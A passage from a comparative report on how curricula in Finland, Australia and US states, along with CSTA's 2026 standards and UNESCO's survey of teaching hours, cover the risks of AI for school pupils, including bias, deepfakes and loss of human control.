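Finland has already tried to make these broad competences more precise. From 2020 to 2023, the Ministry of Education and Culture ran a programme to strengthen media literacy, digital skills and programming (*New Literacies Programme*). In spring 2021, the programme published descriptions of what pupils should be able to do in each area. According to *Empowering Media Literacy Skills*, the descriptions are organised by grade and include assessment criteria. Teachers can use them for free in Finnish or English.

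One reason for the programme was that children's digital skills differed greatly, as found by several studies cited in Better Internet for Kids' *Towards more systematic media literacy, ICT and programming competence*. The differences may come partly from home, but they show that sharing the duty to teach these skills among all teachers had not evened them out.

The descriptions are clearly more useful to a teacher than a phrase like "multiliteracy", because they set out what to expect from a 10-year-old and a 14-year-old. They are based on the core curriculum but don't have its legal force. The 2021 versions came out a year and a half before ChatGPT, so they can't have addressed the chatbots that pupils now use. The Agency has since brought the three areas together in a framework for digital competence, which covers early childhood education to grade 9.

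### Finland's AI guidance of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, the Ministry and the Agency published national recommendations on using AI in education, from early childhood to adult education. They are not a curriculum change, although *National reforms in general school education*, from the EU's education information network Eurydice, lists them among Finland's school reforms. According to Opetushallitus' *Tekoälysuositukset varhaiskasvatukseen, opetukseen ja koulutukseen on julkaistu*, the package sets out legal duties and general recommendations for staff and for the bodies that run schools, along with background material. The Ministry and the Agency consulted teachers, heads, researchers and young people, according to Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training.

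*Koulutuksen järjestäjän suositukset* recommends that education providers give users of AI systems, including learners, enough training to use AI responsibly. This comes close to AI risk content. Other recommendations ask providers to choose tools that serve the curriculum, to be open about when they use AI, and to consider energy use. Pupils could benefit from the training, but a school could provide it as a half-hour talk on permitted tools, and a school that doesn't use AI systems would have little reason to provide it at all.

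In its response to the draft, *Tekoäly varhaiskasvatuksessa ja koulutuksessa* (OAJ, 2025), the Finnish teachers' union OAJ found that the draft thoroughly covered the legal duties of schools that introduce AI systems. This is much more useful to a head teacher buying software than to a history teacher planning a lesson on faked photographs.

The Ministry's 2026 publication comes closer to describing what people should know. Tampere Universities' *Digiopetusuutisia 5/2026* (2026), a newsletter on digital teaching, lists it as a framework for citizens' competence in the age of AI. The framework is for the whole population and doesn't change what the core curriculum requires of a 13-year-old.

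Cities can fill part of the gap. In Turku, TOP-keskus' *Tekoälyn perusteet ja käyttö opiskelussa* (2026) introduces AI to pupils in grades 8 and 9 and to older students. It opens with a three-minute video called "AI as a friend?". This is a promising way to start a discussion of attachment to chatbots, which the national competences don't mention. Pupils in smaller municipalities may have nothing similar.

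### The curriculum reform due in 2028

Finland is now replacing its 2014 core curriculum under a law that its parliament, the Eduskunta, passed in June 2026. According to the Eduskunta, the new core curriculum is due by 31 October 2027, and local curricula based on it should be in use from 1 August 2028. That leaves nine months between the two dates, even less than in England.

The reform is meant to make sure that every pupil learns the basics. Demokraatti reports that the Agency will set national criteria for the marks 5, 8 and 10 in each subject and grade. Finnish schools mark from 4 to 10, and pupils will need at least a 5 in every subject to move up a grade. The Suomen hallitus bill calls for fewer, clearer aims in each subject, and its summary of the reform's purpose does not mention AI.

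Niemelä (2026) reports in *Jättimäistä opetussuunnitelmaa tehdään kiireellä* that working groups are drafting the text one subject at a time. They have until the end of autumn 2026, and the public consultation is due early in 2027. Hannele Cantell, a University of Helsinki lecturer who has worked on curricula and textbooks for over 30 years, told Niemelä that the groups had too little time to take proper account of recent research on their subjects. Some groups asked for more time but did not get it.

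This matters more for AI than for most topics because the relevant research is so new. A group that is short of time and has been told to cut content will find it easier to keep a familiar line about judging sources than to write a good one about AI-generated text. Nearly all textbooks for grades 1 to 9 also need rewriting in about a year and a half, which Cantell considers close to impossible. Teachers may therefore start teaching the new curriculum in 2028 with old textbooks.

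### How version 9 of the Australian Curriculum works

The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA) writes a national curriculum that runs from Foundation (the first year of school) to Year 10. Education ministers endorsed the current version, version 9, in 2022. The curriculum has three dimensions: learning areas such as mathematics, general capabilities such as Digital Literacy, and cross-curriculum priorities such as sustainability.

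Each subject's main text consists of content descriptions, each with a code, that set out what teachers are to teach. Below them are elaborations, which illustrate how a teacher might do this. A school can teach the whole curriculum without using any elaborations. In *Australian Curriculum*, a set of notes on version 9, the teacher djplaner describes them as "suggestions of how to teach the content".

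The two main subjects for AI in the Australian Curriculum are Digital Technologies and Mathematics. AI fits naturally into Digital Technologies, which covers data, algorithms, programming, privacy and security. Pupils take Digital Technologies until Year 8, but ACARA's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* explains that further study of technologies is elective in Years 9 and 10. Mathematics stays compulsory, so it is the only one of the two subjects that many pupils take after about age 14.

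### Where the Australian text names AI

ACARA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a table for Years 7 and 8, shows which parts of version 9 of the Australian Curriculum a teacher can use to teach about AI. None of the 18 content descriptions for Digital Technologies in those years mentions AI, but the elaborations do.

| Subject and code | Content description | Optional elaboration |
|---|---|---|
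| Digital Technologies, AC9TDI8P01 | "acquire, store and validate data from a range of sources" | "ensuring that the data used to train an AI model minimises any potential biases" |
| Digital Technologies, AC9TDI8P10 | Evaluate digital solutions, including their "possible future impact" | "discussing the risks and consequences of AI-generated content on social media platforms" |
| Digital Technologies, AC9TDI8P14 | "investigate and manage the digital footprint" that systems collect | Explaining how "convincing deep fake videos" can come from short clips of a person |
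| Year 8 mathematics, AC9M8ST01 | "investigate techniques for data collection", including sampling | "recognising the need to mitigate any potential bias" when training AI |

ACARA describes the curriculum as covering AI through "explicit content" in mathematics and technologies. This overstates the coverage in Years 7 and 8, because a teacher can meet AC9TDI8P01 without covering AI by using another suggestion under the same code, a survey about canteen food.

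The elaborations also focus more on using and building AI than on its risks. The table lists 11 elaborations on AI for Digital Technologies. Three name a harm (biased output, misinformation and deepfakes), and one has pupils check a model's classifications against labels made by hand. The other seven include writing better prompts and choosing among several AI-made designs.

Still, the four on risk are well chosen. The one on training data describes a model that learns from a single demographic group and then fails for a more diverse population. It is as specific as anything in Hong Kong's module, and it appears beside compulsory content on data quality, so a teacher can easily include it.

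### Digital Literacy, Ethical Understanding and the AI resource

Pupils are supposed to develop the general capabilities through the learning areas, so Digital Literacy and Ethical Understanding have no lessons of their own. Digital Literacy includes judging information, protecting data and staying safe online. Ethical Understanding covers ethical concepts and reasoning, and ACARA connects it with bias, fairness and the rights of people whose data an AI system uses.

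ACARA drew these parts together in a "Curriculum connection" on AI, a guide to where AI fits into the existing curriculum. It launched the guide in March 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT's release, with *New resource for teachers to support Australian students in understanding AI* (ACARA, 2024). Furze welcomed the guide as practical work in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Curriculum*, but was not an independent reviewer, having given ACARA feedback on a draft.

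The guide covers far more risks than the content descriptions do. It explains that generative AI picks statistically likely results, which need not be true. It covers job losses and algorithmic discrimination in policing, healthcare and recruitment. The environmental section mentions AI's use of water and rare minerals as well as energy. The guide also warns that AI tools can mistake English learners' formal writing for copied text, which could get those pupils into trouble at school.

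ACARA's guidance on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples has no close equivalent in the other countries' documents. ACARA advises teachers that AI systems can give wrong information about these peoples, and that pupils should not treat a language model as they would a living person with cultural knowledge. It also raises data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their communities, lands and resources. China's curriculum documents instead apply the idea of sovereignty to the state's control of technology.

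Much of the guide's text for teachers is worded as suggestions. Pupils "could consider" where a model's data came from, and "may explore" how a chatbot responds to different questions. This suits a resource where teachers are meant to make their own connections, but a teacher could follow the guide closely and still leave out any particular harm.

Australia's national framework for generative AI in schools has six principles and 25 guiding statements, most of them about how schools use AI tools. One is that schools should teach students how generative AI works, including its "potential limitations and biases". The framework is guidance, but this statement about teaching is unusually direct for a document of its kind.

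### Risk types in the two national curricula

The Finnish entries are broad aims that a lesson on AI could serve. The Australian columns separate content descriptions from optional material.

| Risk type | Finland: 2014 core curriculum | Australia: content descriptions for Digital Technologies, Years 7–8 | Australia: elaborations and AI guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Judging texts of all kinds | Validating data | False output; checking a model's classifications |
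| Bias and privacy | Safe and responsible use of technology; AI bias not named | Digital footprint; bias not named | Skewed training data; unfair decisions; Indigenous data |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Media literacy in general | Phishing and other cyber threats | Deepfakes and automated misinformation |
| Effects on the user | Healthy use of technology; chatbots not named | Not named | Designs that influence people without their knowledge |
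| Effects on society | Technology and a sustainable future, in general terms | Possible future impact of digital solutions | Jobs, energy, water and minerals |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | Not named | Not named | Superintelligence mentioned, without this risk |

ACARA's guide divides AI into narrow, general and superintelligent stages, and reports that experts place current systems in the narrow stage. That label fits a face recognition program much better than today's chatbots and agents, which handle a very wide range of tasks. The guide doesn't discuss what might happen if people could no longer correct a system in one of the later stages. It does call for human responsibility over predictive algorithms, but as a way to catch bias and discrimination.

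### New South Wales and the limits of a national text

State and territory authorities decide how their schools use ACARA's curriculum, which does not bind schools by itself. Some authorities have schools teach it more or less as written, and others rewrite it.

Schools in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, follow syllabuses from the NSW Education Standards Authority, which draw on the national curriculum but have their own outcomes. In Years 7 and 8, the state combines digital technologies with design and other practical work in a single Technology course. A national content description such as AC9TDI8P14 therefore reaches pupils there only if the authority writes something similar into its syllabus. Even then, the authority can leave out the accompanying examples, such as an elaboration on deepfakes.

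The state documents that ACARA's guide lists for New South Wales don't fill this gap. They include the education department's guidelines on using generative AI, as well as staff resources behind a login. Most of the other states' entries are similar, with policies on generative AI or on cheating in assessments. (Western Australia's exam course, which researchers have checked for AI risk content, is a separate case.)

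Australia's national curriculum can change quickly when ministers want it to. On 6 November 2026, ACARA announced revisions that ministers had endorsed and planned to publish the new text by the end of the month. New England Times' *Curriculum shake-up from maths to civics* (2026) reports that the revisions include more emphasis on "responsible and ethical online behaviour" in Digital Technologies. The change came from a review of antisemitism and Australian values. A teacher could use it to discuss pupils who make fake images of classmates, but the report does not mention AI.

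### Where a 13-year-old would learn about AI-made false images

A 13-year-old in Finland is usually in grade 7. Under the core curriculum, all of the pupil's teachers share responsibility for multiliteracy. A lesson on false images is most likely in Finnish and literature, where pupils judge texts, or in visual arts, where they study how people make pictures. A history teacher could compare a deepfake with an old propaganda photograph, and a health education teacher could discuss sexual images. The school might also choose the topic for its multidisciplinary module. None of these lessons is required, and in Turku the city's own AI material starts in grade 8.

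Euronews (2025) reported that Finnish children learn some signs of a fake video, picture or audio clip, such as that it provokes a strong emotional reaction. Such a reaction is a useful prompt to stop and check, but a poor test of whether an image is fake, since a real photograph of a war or an earthquake provokes strong feelings too. ACARA's guide warns that people will become less and less able to recognise deepfakes through critical thinking alone, which is a good reason to teach pupils to trace where an image came from.

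In Australia, a pupil of the same age is usually in Year 7 or 8 and takes Digital Technologies. The route from curriculum to lesson is much easier to follow there. A teacher planning lessons on digital footprints would see an elaboration on deepfakes under the content description AC9TDI8P14, and might explain how a few clips from a pupil's public account are enough to make a convincing fake. But another elaboration under the same code covers how music services choose songs, so a class could satisfy the content description by studying playlists and never discuss deepfakes. The lesson could also fall in either year, because the content descriptions cover Years 7 and 8 together.

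What pupils in New South Wales learn about the risks of AI-made content depends on the state syllabus and how their Technology teacher interprets it. Neither Finland's nor Australia's national curriculum is as specific about these risks as England's relationships guidance, which requires secondary pupils to learn that some of what they see on social media is AI-made.

### The argument over shared competences

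The argument for this design is that schools can respond to new technology without a new curriculum. A Finnish teacher who already covered unreliable sources could have added chatbots the week ChatGPT appeared, and the 2014 curriculum would have fully supported it. South Korea's detailed curriculum and ChatGPT came out three weeks apart, so the curriculum doesn't cover chatbots, and pupils will follow it for years. Similarly, ACARA could link AI to version 9 of Australia's curriculum without waiting for version 10.

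There is also a good educational argument for teaching the same risk in several subjects. False images distort evidence in history, whereas in health education the main concern is the person in the picture. Pupils who meet the risk in different subjects may be better at recognising it outside school.

The argument against spreading this content across subjects is that no single subject teacher is responsible for it. A mathematics teacher who runs short of time will cut the discussion of deepfakes before the algebra, and can reasonably assume that a colleague has covered it. Finnish schools have had trouble combining the shared competences with separate subjects since before AI was an issue. Faktabaari's 2025 English-language guide for teachers adds that education authorities had struggled to keep their guidance and training up to date as AI advanced, and that this put teachers in a difficult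 position. Teachers who don't know what has changed can make little use of their freedom to adapt lessons.

In a statement on a government draft about digitalisation, OAJ (2026) objected that the draft referred to updating skills only in general terms and set no binding descriptions of competence for each level of education. The passage is mainly about support for teachers' digital skills, so it is only indirect evidence of what the union wants pupils to learn. Finnish teachers and heads also favour more precise national rules on assessment. In the survey of 4,190 of them that Suomen hallitus cites, 88% wanted those rules to be the same across the country.

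The need for flexibility is a reason to keep a curriculum's competences broad, but it doesn't justify leaving AI unnamed. Finland changed its core curriculum for other purposes and had the new wording in local curricula within eight months. Australia added to Digital Technologies in response to a review of antisemitism. Either country could keep its shared competences and still give one subject a sentence such as "explain why an AI system can produce a convincing but false image or answer, and check one against other sources". Teachers of other subjects would still be free to build on it.

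In Finland, where such a sentence appears will soon matter more. From 2028, the criteria for moving up a grade will be tied to individual subjects. If the working group for Finnish and literature includes AI-generated text in its criteria, teachers will have to assess what pupils know about it. If AI stays within multiliteracy in general, it will compete for lesson time with material that pupils must master to pass the year.

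## State standards and laws in the United States

The United States has no national curriculum, and federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling what schools teach. Each state writes its own standards, and school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, choose the courses and materials. Teaching about AI therefore varies a good deal from place to place, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found around 2024. A state standard on AI risk may reach only the pupils whose district offers a course based on it.

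### How many states cover AI

In January 2026, 45 of the 50 states had computer science standards. Stanford HAI reports how much AI content they had.

| AI content in the computer science standards | States |
|---|---|
| Significant | 6 |
| Minimal, usually only in high school | 29 |
| None | 10 |
| No computer science standards | 5 |

Alabama and Wisconsin had also published drafts with significant AI content, but these were revisions of existing standards, so both states still belong in one of the lower rows. The official computer science standards in 44 states therefore had little or nothing on AI.

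The line between "minimal" and "significant" is a matter of judgement. Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science, found only four states that emphasised AI in their standards in December 2025, a month before the count of six. Both counts include AI content of any kind, so a state could score well on either with standards that are mostly about building models.

### Where the leading states put AI

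The six states whose standards include significant AI content adopted them between 2022 and 2025. They organise that content quite differently, and Stanford HAI describes each state's approach.

| State | Year | Earliest grade | Where AI content sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2022 | Kindergarten | Its own strand, one of six |
| Colorado | 2024 | 2 | Its own strand, one of six |
| Florida | 2024 | 1 | "Technological Impact" (grades 1–12) and "Emerging Technology" (grades 6–12) |
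| Virginia | 2024 | 4 | "Computing Systems", "Data and Analysis" and "Impacts of Computing" |
| North Dakota | 2025 | Kindergarten | Parts of three strands, including "Impacts of AI" |
| Arkansas | 2025 | 9 | One elective course |
| Alabama (draft) | 2025 | 1 | Spread across the subject, with an "AI" tag on each standard |
| Wisconsin (draft) | 2025 | Pre-kindergarten to grade 5 band | "Emerging Technologies" and "Impacts of Data Science" |

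These headings give only a rough idea of the risk content. North Dakota's "Impacts of AI" is the most promising because a teacher can't cover it without discussing what AI does to people, though there is no specific harm in the heading. Florida has AI content under an "impact" heading in every grade from 1 to 12, so pupils could return to the subject many times. Virginia's "Data and Analysis" could easily include biased data and privacy, but pupils there don't reach AI until they are about 9. Teachers in Colorado are unlikely to overlook AI because it has its own strand, but that strand could be entirely technical.

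Judging by the headings alone, the risk type most likely to be covered in Florida, Virginia and North Dakota is effects on society, followed in Virginia by bias and privacy. None of the headings suggests coverage of deepfakes, dependence on chatbots or loss of human control.

Florida also has an optional career programme in AI, which its education department developed with the University of Florida. The first of its four courses, "AI in the World", covers the role of data and ethics in AI. When CSET looked, 13 high schools had adopted the programme or planned to.

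### Ohio's AI strand

Ohio was the first of the six to adopt its standards, in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI strand in the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio's Learning Standards for Computer Science* (2022) has outcomes for every grade from kindergarten to grade 8 and for two high school levels. Its five topics come from AI4K12, a working group that wrote some of the first guidelines for teaching AI in American schools. Four are technical, including perception (how computers interpret images and sound), and the fifth is societal impacts.

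| Grade | Outcome, or the part that concerns harm or limits | Risk type |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | "Discuss if artificial intelligence is good or bad" | None specified |
| 2 | "Discuss AI and how it can be used for good or bad" | Misuse, loosely |
| 4 | "Give examples of bias to demonstrate how it can affect specific groups of people" | Bias and privacy |
| 5 | "Demonstrate a limitation of computer perception" | Errors and limits |
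| 6 | "identify the limitations of machine learning" | Errors and limits |
| 8 | "identify how bias can be introduced if the training set is not properly balanced" | Bias and privacy |
| 9–12, foundational | "Critically explore the positive and negative impacts of an AI system" | None specified |
| 9–12, advanced | "investigate imbalances in training data in terms of gender, age, ethnicity" | Bias and privacy |

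Bias is the strand's main topic. The word appears in 15 outcomes, 14 of them for grades 3 to 8. In a sensible sequence, pupils define bias in grade 3, explain in grade 4 how machine learning can create it, and by grade 8 describe how designers can prevent it. This is more thorough than anything on bias in the Asian and English documents, where the topic usually gets a single lesson or phrase.

The strand covers much less in high school. The foundational level no longer includes bias. Its only outcome on AI's possible effects on society is a broad one about "positive and negative impacts," which a pupil could meet with a presentation on self-driving cars.

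Pupils learn that machines have limits, but no outcome covers checking whether an AI system's answer is true. The closest outcome, for grade 3, is "Use AI to answer questions and describe how the answer is reasonable." This wording presupposes that the answer is reasonable, so a child who follows it will practise defending AI's answers instead of doubting them. In grade 7, pupils explain what makes a chatbot's replies seem human, and in grade 8 they build a simple chatbot. Either task could lead to a discussion of why people become attached to chatbots or why chatbots invent facts, but neither outcome mentions these problems.

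Some phrases can suggest more coverage of AI risks than there is, as in England's 2013 programme. Grade 6 pupils explain "how humans have control in curating training datasets", but this outcome concerns bias. Grade 3 pupils identify tasks to understand "how humans rely on AI", but the outcome doesn't treat reliance as a problem. The cybersecurity strand includes "cyber terrorist groups" as a kind of hacker, without linking them to AI or to weapons.

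The other strands cover most of the privacy content, as in China's standards. Grade 5 pupils learn about the risks of connected devices, including identity theft and tracking, and grade 8 pupils study data that automated systems collect without people noticing.

### Why Ohio's schools can ignore the strand

Ohio's legislature ordered the State Board of Education to update the computer science standards by 30 September 2022 (Ohio Revised Code, 2021). The law placed no duty on schools, and the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce tells districts on its web page *Ohio's Learning Standards for Computer Science* that they "are not mandated to include these standards in any school offerings". Districts may therefore leave out all of the standards' outcomes on bias.

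Ohio has a second set of standards, on technology, for teachers of every subject. Schools were to implement them fully in 2025–26, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio's Learning Standards for Technology*. They could have brought teaching about AI risks into subjects that all pupils take, but they don't mention AI by name. The state adopted the student standards of ISTE, an association for technology in education, which leave the term out so that they don't become outdated quickly.

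In *Ohio's Learning Standards for Technology* (2025), the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce added AI to the descriptions of three strands. All three additions concern pupils' own use of AI. One refers to "making safe, legal, and ethical decisions using Artificial Intelligence", and the other two mention chatbots as a research tool and prompt engineering as a way to communicate. For outcomes about AI itself, the document directs readers to the computer science strand, which districts don't have to teach.

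### The teachers' association's new standards

Most states draw on a model from the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) when they write standards. The 2017 version of that model became the de facto national standard. It includes very little on AI, and only in high school, which helps explain why 29 states have the same pattern.

The association released revised computer science standards on 14 July 2026 at its conference in New Orleans, according to the San Diego County Office of Education's *CSTA Computer Science Standards 2026 Released at July National Conference* (2026). Twenty-five people from 18 states, most of them teachers or teacher trainers, wrote the standards, and about 450 reviewed them. The funders included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell AI. Their funding doesn't seem to have prevented criticism of their products, since pupils are to study biased hiring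 algorithms and the environmental effects of data centres.

*2026 CSTA PK–12 Computer Science Standards* (Twarek, Koressel and colleagues, 2026) spreads AI across all five areas of the subject, while Ohio and Colorado give it a separate strand. Twarek, Koressel and colleagues also spread ethics across the five areas, because their research suggested that schools teach it inconsistently when standards keep it separate. This looks like Finland's approach, but where a school has a computer science course, one teacher is responsible for all five areas.

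The foundational standards, which are for every pupil, build up as follows:

- In grade 2, pupils distinguish ways of collecting data, "including those that may lead to inaccurate or biased data".
- In grade 4, they investigate what computing does to natural resources and the environment, and how an algorithm can put some groups at a disadvantage.
- In grade 5, they train a model and judge when a computer is the wrong tool. Translating a simple sentence is a good job for AI, for example, and deciding who gets the last slice of pizza is not.
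- In middle school (grades 6 to 8), they reduce bias in a model by improving its training data, evaluate its limitations, and study how automation creates and replaces jobs.
- In high school, they "evaluate AI-generated output to assess bias, accuracy, and potential harms".

The high-school outcome is the clearest in the American documents on confident but false answers, the error that pupils meet most often. It lists three things to look for, and a teacher can test pupils on it by giving them a chatbot's answer that contains a mistake.

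Each standard also has a "boundary statement", a paragraph on what pupils should and shouldn't have to do. This reduces the vagueness that makes curricula hard to compare. For example, one high-school standard is to evaluate the "societal and environmental impacts of an emerging technology", which could cover many topics. Its boundary statement requires pupils to consider both positive and negative effects, and gives the example of generative AI in education, which can tutor pupils but can also help them cheat and disadvantage those without access. The example is optional, so a class could study virtual reality instead.

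### How pupils are to evaluate harm

Twarek and colleagues want lessons to go beyond isolated cases of bad actors or accidents. They want pupils to identify first the kind of harm (such as discrimination or misinformation), then the mechanism that produced it (such as skewed data or a company's incentives), and then what could reduce it. In one suggested activity, high-school pupils audit an AI system by testing it methodically for bias and unexpected results. This is much more demanding than the "good or bad" discussions in Ohio, and it would work for most of the six risk types.

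The standards present ethics as a matter for discussion with no single right answer, and teachers are not supposed to dictate moral rules. This approach suits questions such as who should be responsible when an AI system makes a bad medical decision. It would work badly for factual questions, but those are mostly in separate learning outcomes.

They hope pupils will come to see AI's mistakes as "predictable consequences of gaps in training data", but this explanation is too simple. It fits an image classifier that has seen few dogs, but a chatbot can invent a book title even on a subject that its training data covered well. A pupil who learned only this explanation might trust a chatbot most on popular topics and stop checking its answers.

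### The nearest any of these texts comes to loss of control

High-school pupils are to debate the differences between human and artificial intelligence and "their implications for consciousness, ethics, and human responsibility". According to the standard's boundary statement, the debate may include artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks), accountability and "decision-making authority". The standard is foundational, which means it is intended for all pupils.

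It comes closer to loss of human control than anything in the national curricula of the other countries. A class that asks who should have authority over a very capable system can easily go on to ask what happens if people can't take that authority back. But the standard doesn't raise that question, and a class could spend the whole lesson on whether machines are conscious. (Ohio has a similar outcome, on "the issues of AI and consciousness", only at the advanced level.)

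Pupils who choose to specialise in AI have a more practical standard. They plan safeguards that ensure "meaningful human involvement in decision-making", such as a rule that a doctor must make the final diagnosis after an AI system recommends one. This teaches human oversight well as a design choice, but it assumes that the system will accept the doctor's decision. Pupils "are not expected to develop formal methods for verifying AI safety", which is reasonable at 17.

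Another part of the text, however, could lead teachers who take it literally to tell pupils that loss of control is a myth. Twarek and colleagues list the idea that technology is "outside of human control" among the "techno-myths" that pupils should learn to question. They are objecting to the excuse that nobody is to blame for what technology does, and they are right that people make the decisions behind it. But people can be responsible for building a system and still be unable to stop it later.

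| Risk type | Ohio, 2022 | CSTA, 2026: for all pupils | CSTA, 2026: AI specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Limits of machine learning and computer perception | Accuracy of AI output; limitations of models | Limitations of AI systems |
| Bias and privacy | Bias, mostly in grades 3–8; privacy in other strands | Biased training data; personal data | Testing models across groups; data taken without consent |
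| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | AI used "for good or bad"; deepfakes not named | Cyber attacks and social engineering; deepfakes not named | Not named |
| Effects on the user | Not named | Harms from a person's use of digital tools; chatbots not named | Human well-being, in general terms |
| Effects on society | Positive and negative impacts | Jobs, the environment and unequal access | Energy, water and electronic waste |
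| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | Not named | Debate on human responsibility for AI | Human involvement in decisions |

American computing standards are strong on bias and AI's effects on society but weak on deepfakes and emotional dependence on AI, the reverse of the pattern in Singapore and England. States may cover these weaker areas in health or media literacy lessons.

### How soon the new standards could reach pupils

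The association's standards apply in a state only once that state adopts or adapts them. Stanford HAI expects most states to have similar AI standards within five years. That seems plausible, since states followed the 2017 model closely. On that timeline, though, some pupils now in middle school will leave school before their state changes its standards. Twarek and colleagues count 46 states with computer science standards, one more than in January, so either a state has adopted its first set or the two counts use different definitions.

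The standards are also designed for 20 to 40 hours of computer science a year in primary school, then the equivalent of a full-year course in middle school and another in high school. Few American pupils get that much, since only about 6% of high-school pupils take computer science in a given year. A school with less time will have to cut material, and the debate on human and artificial intelligence is easier to drop than programming.

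### Laws on graduation and AI literacy

Tennessee requires computer science but isn't among the states with significant AI content. Under a 2022 policy, its districts must teach the state's computer science standards, and pupils who started high school in 2024–25 or later need one credit in the subject to graduate. The share of Tennessee high schools that offer computer science rose from 61% to 83% in a year. Pupils could still earn the credit without learning much about AI's risks.

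Arkansas has a graduation requirement and AI standards, but the AI standards belong to a third-level course in data analytics and machine learning, and pupils can meet the requirement with a more basic course. North Dakota links the two more closely. A 2023 law, House Bill 1398, requires its schools to teach computer science and cybersecurity from kindergarten to grade 12, and the state's 2025 standards include AI from kindergarten onward.

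Even pupils who take advanced computer science courses may not learn about AI's limits, harms and risks. Stanford HAI says that Advanced Placement (AP) Computer Science, a common route to university-level work, has no AI-specific content, but it also describes one of the AP courses as covering some foundational AI concepts.

California has instead addressed AI literacy through subjects that every pupil studies. The state publishes curriculum frameworks to guide teachers and textbook publishers. Under Assembly Bill 2876, a 2024 law, the commission that drafts them must consider adding AI literacy when the state next revises the frameworks for mathematics, science, and history and social science after 1 January 2025. It must also consider AI literacy when it sets criteria for new textbooks in those subjects. The law's definition of AI literacy includes the limitations, implications and ethics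 of AI.

The law requires the commission only to "consider" AI literacy, so the commission could discuss it, decide against it and still comply. The law also sets no date by which schools must teach it. If the commission does act, the law could reach more pupils than Ohio's strand, because nearly every pupil would see a mathematics textbook with a chapter on biased data.

| State and measure | Who must act | What they must do | By when |
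|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2022 policy | Districts and pupils | Teach computer science; earn one credit | Pupils entering high school from 2024–25 |
| California, 2024 law | A state commission | Consider AI literacy in frameworks and textbook criteria | The next revisions after 1 January 2025 |
| Ohio, 2025 law | Districts and some independent public schools | Adopt a policy on the use of AI | 1 July 2026 |

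Ohio's law, which appears in CounselStack's *Ohio Statutes*, is the only one of the three that requires schools to act on AI by a fixed date, and it concerns rules for using AI. Districts may adopt the state's model policy, which contains no learning standards for AI, according to Government Technology's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology*. An Ohio district can therefore meet its legal duty on AI without teaching students about it.

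### The federal order of April 2025

The main federal measure is an executive order of April 2025, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth". It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for pupils, the Presidential AI Challenge. It also calls for partnerships with companies and other organisations to produce teaching resources, and directs several federal agencies to favour AI when they fund research, teacher training and apprenticeships.

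Stanford HAI lists the order's aims as early exposure to AI, the use of AI in teaching, and better training for teachers. None concerns errors, bias, misuse or any other harm. Much like Singapore's computing syllabuses, the order treats AI mainly as a skill that young people need.

The omission matters less than it would in South Korea or England, because a US president can't write the curriculum for American schools. But districts that lack money and trained teachers will tend to build the courses that grants pay for and use the free materials that come with them. A district could spend a federal grant on lessons about deepfakes or biased data if the terms allowed it, but the order's stated aims don't particularly encourage this.

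## Counted and estimated classroom hours

Some official documents set hours for AI lessons, some set hours only for a wider computing subject, and others set none. The only large international dataset on AI teaching time is one UNESCO collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for its study of government-endorsed curricula. Few official hour counts since then list AI risk content separately, so its share has to be estimated.

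### How UNESCO got its figures

UNESCO sent one survey to its 193 member states and a nearly identical one to more than 10,000 companies, charities and other organisations. Fifty-one member states replied, and 29 countries and one territory completed the full survey. The researchers followed up by email, interviewed officials and developers, and excluded curricula that lacked AI learning outcomes or government endorsement. That left 14 curricula in use in 11 countries, plus seven in development. The researchers added curricula from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and MIT as benchmarks.

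The hours come from survey responses, not from timing lessons. Respondents gave the total learning hours at each of four levels, from early primary to high school. Government representatives then estimated the percentage of time for each topic from their own knowledge of the curriculum, though some couldn't because regions or schools decide how to divide the time. For the company and MIT curricula, the researchers worked out the percentages from the course content.

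Respondents also differed in what they counted. Where AI was part of a computing subject, some may have left out programming and data skills because they saw these as computing rather than AI. Others seem to have counted much more than AI. Austria's 144-hour Data Science and Artificial Intelligence course also teaches pupils to print files, design presentations and use a word processor.

### A median of 21 hours a year

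Twenty-two of the curricula in the study had usable figures for hours. Their median time for AI was 21 hours a year, and the mean was 58.

The mean is much higher than the median because a few courses were very long. Five of the 22 took 150 hours a year or more, and at least four of those five were company courses or elective technology tracks. Another five took fewer than five hours a year, and the shortest courses were all part of another subject. The median is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary pupil got, but it still gives every curriculum equal weight, so an elective track in Qatar counts as much as China's national curriculum. UNESCO could not weight the figures by number of pupils because many respondents didn't have those numbers or weren't allowed to release them.

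The averages by age are even less reliable. The figure of 33.3 hours per grade for kindergarten to grade 2 comes from Qatar alone, the only country that set aside time for AI at that age.

### What "ethics and social impact" included

On average, 24% of curriculum time went to a category called "ethics and social impact", 41% to foundations such as programming and data skills, and 25% to understanding, using and developing AI. The remaining 10% was unspecified.

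Half of this time, which was nearly a quarter of the total, was for applications of AI in other fields, such as art, music, science and health. A lesson in which pupils compose a tune with an AI tool could count towards it. The ethics of AI took only 7% of curriculum time, and social implications, such as lost jobs and new laws, took 5%.

Those two topics are the closest match to AI risk content, so 12% is a better starting point than 24%. Even 12% is approximate, because a lesson on AI ethics can include good uses of AI, and a lesson on data can cover bias without being labelled as ethics.

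Of the 21 curricula with percentages, 17 covered ethics and 12 covered social implications. Among the curricula that covered each topic, the median total over the whole curriculum was 6 hours for ethics and 7.3 hours for social implications. Hong Kong's later module gives these topics less time, with 3.5 hours for ethics, work and society combined.

### Why the percentages mislead

A large share of a very short course can be less time than a tiny share of a long one.

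| Curriculum | Total hours | Share for ethics and social impact | Hours for ethics and social impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, Informatics and Programming | About 3.3 | 60% | 2 |
| Jordan, Digital Skills (in development at the time) | About 3.3 | 60% | 2 |
| Austria, Data Science and Artificial Intelligence | 144 | 35%, or under 10% | 50, or under 14.4 |
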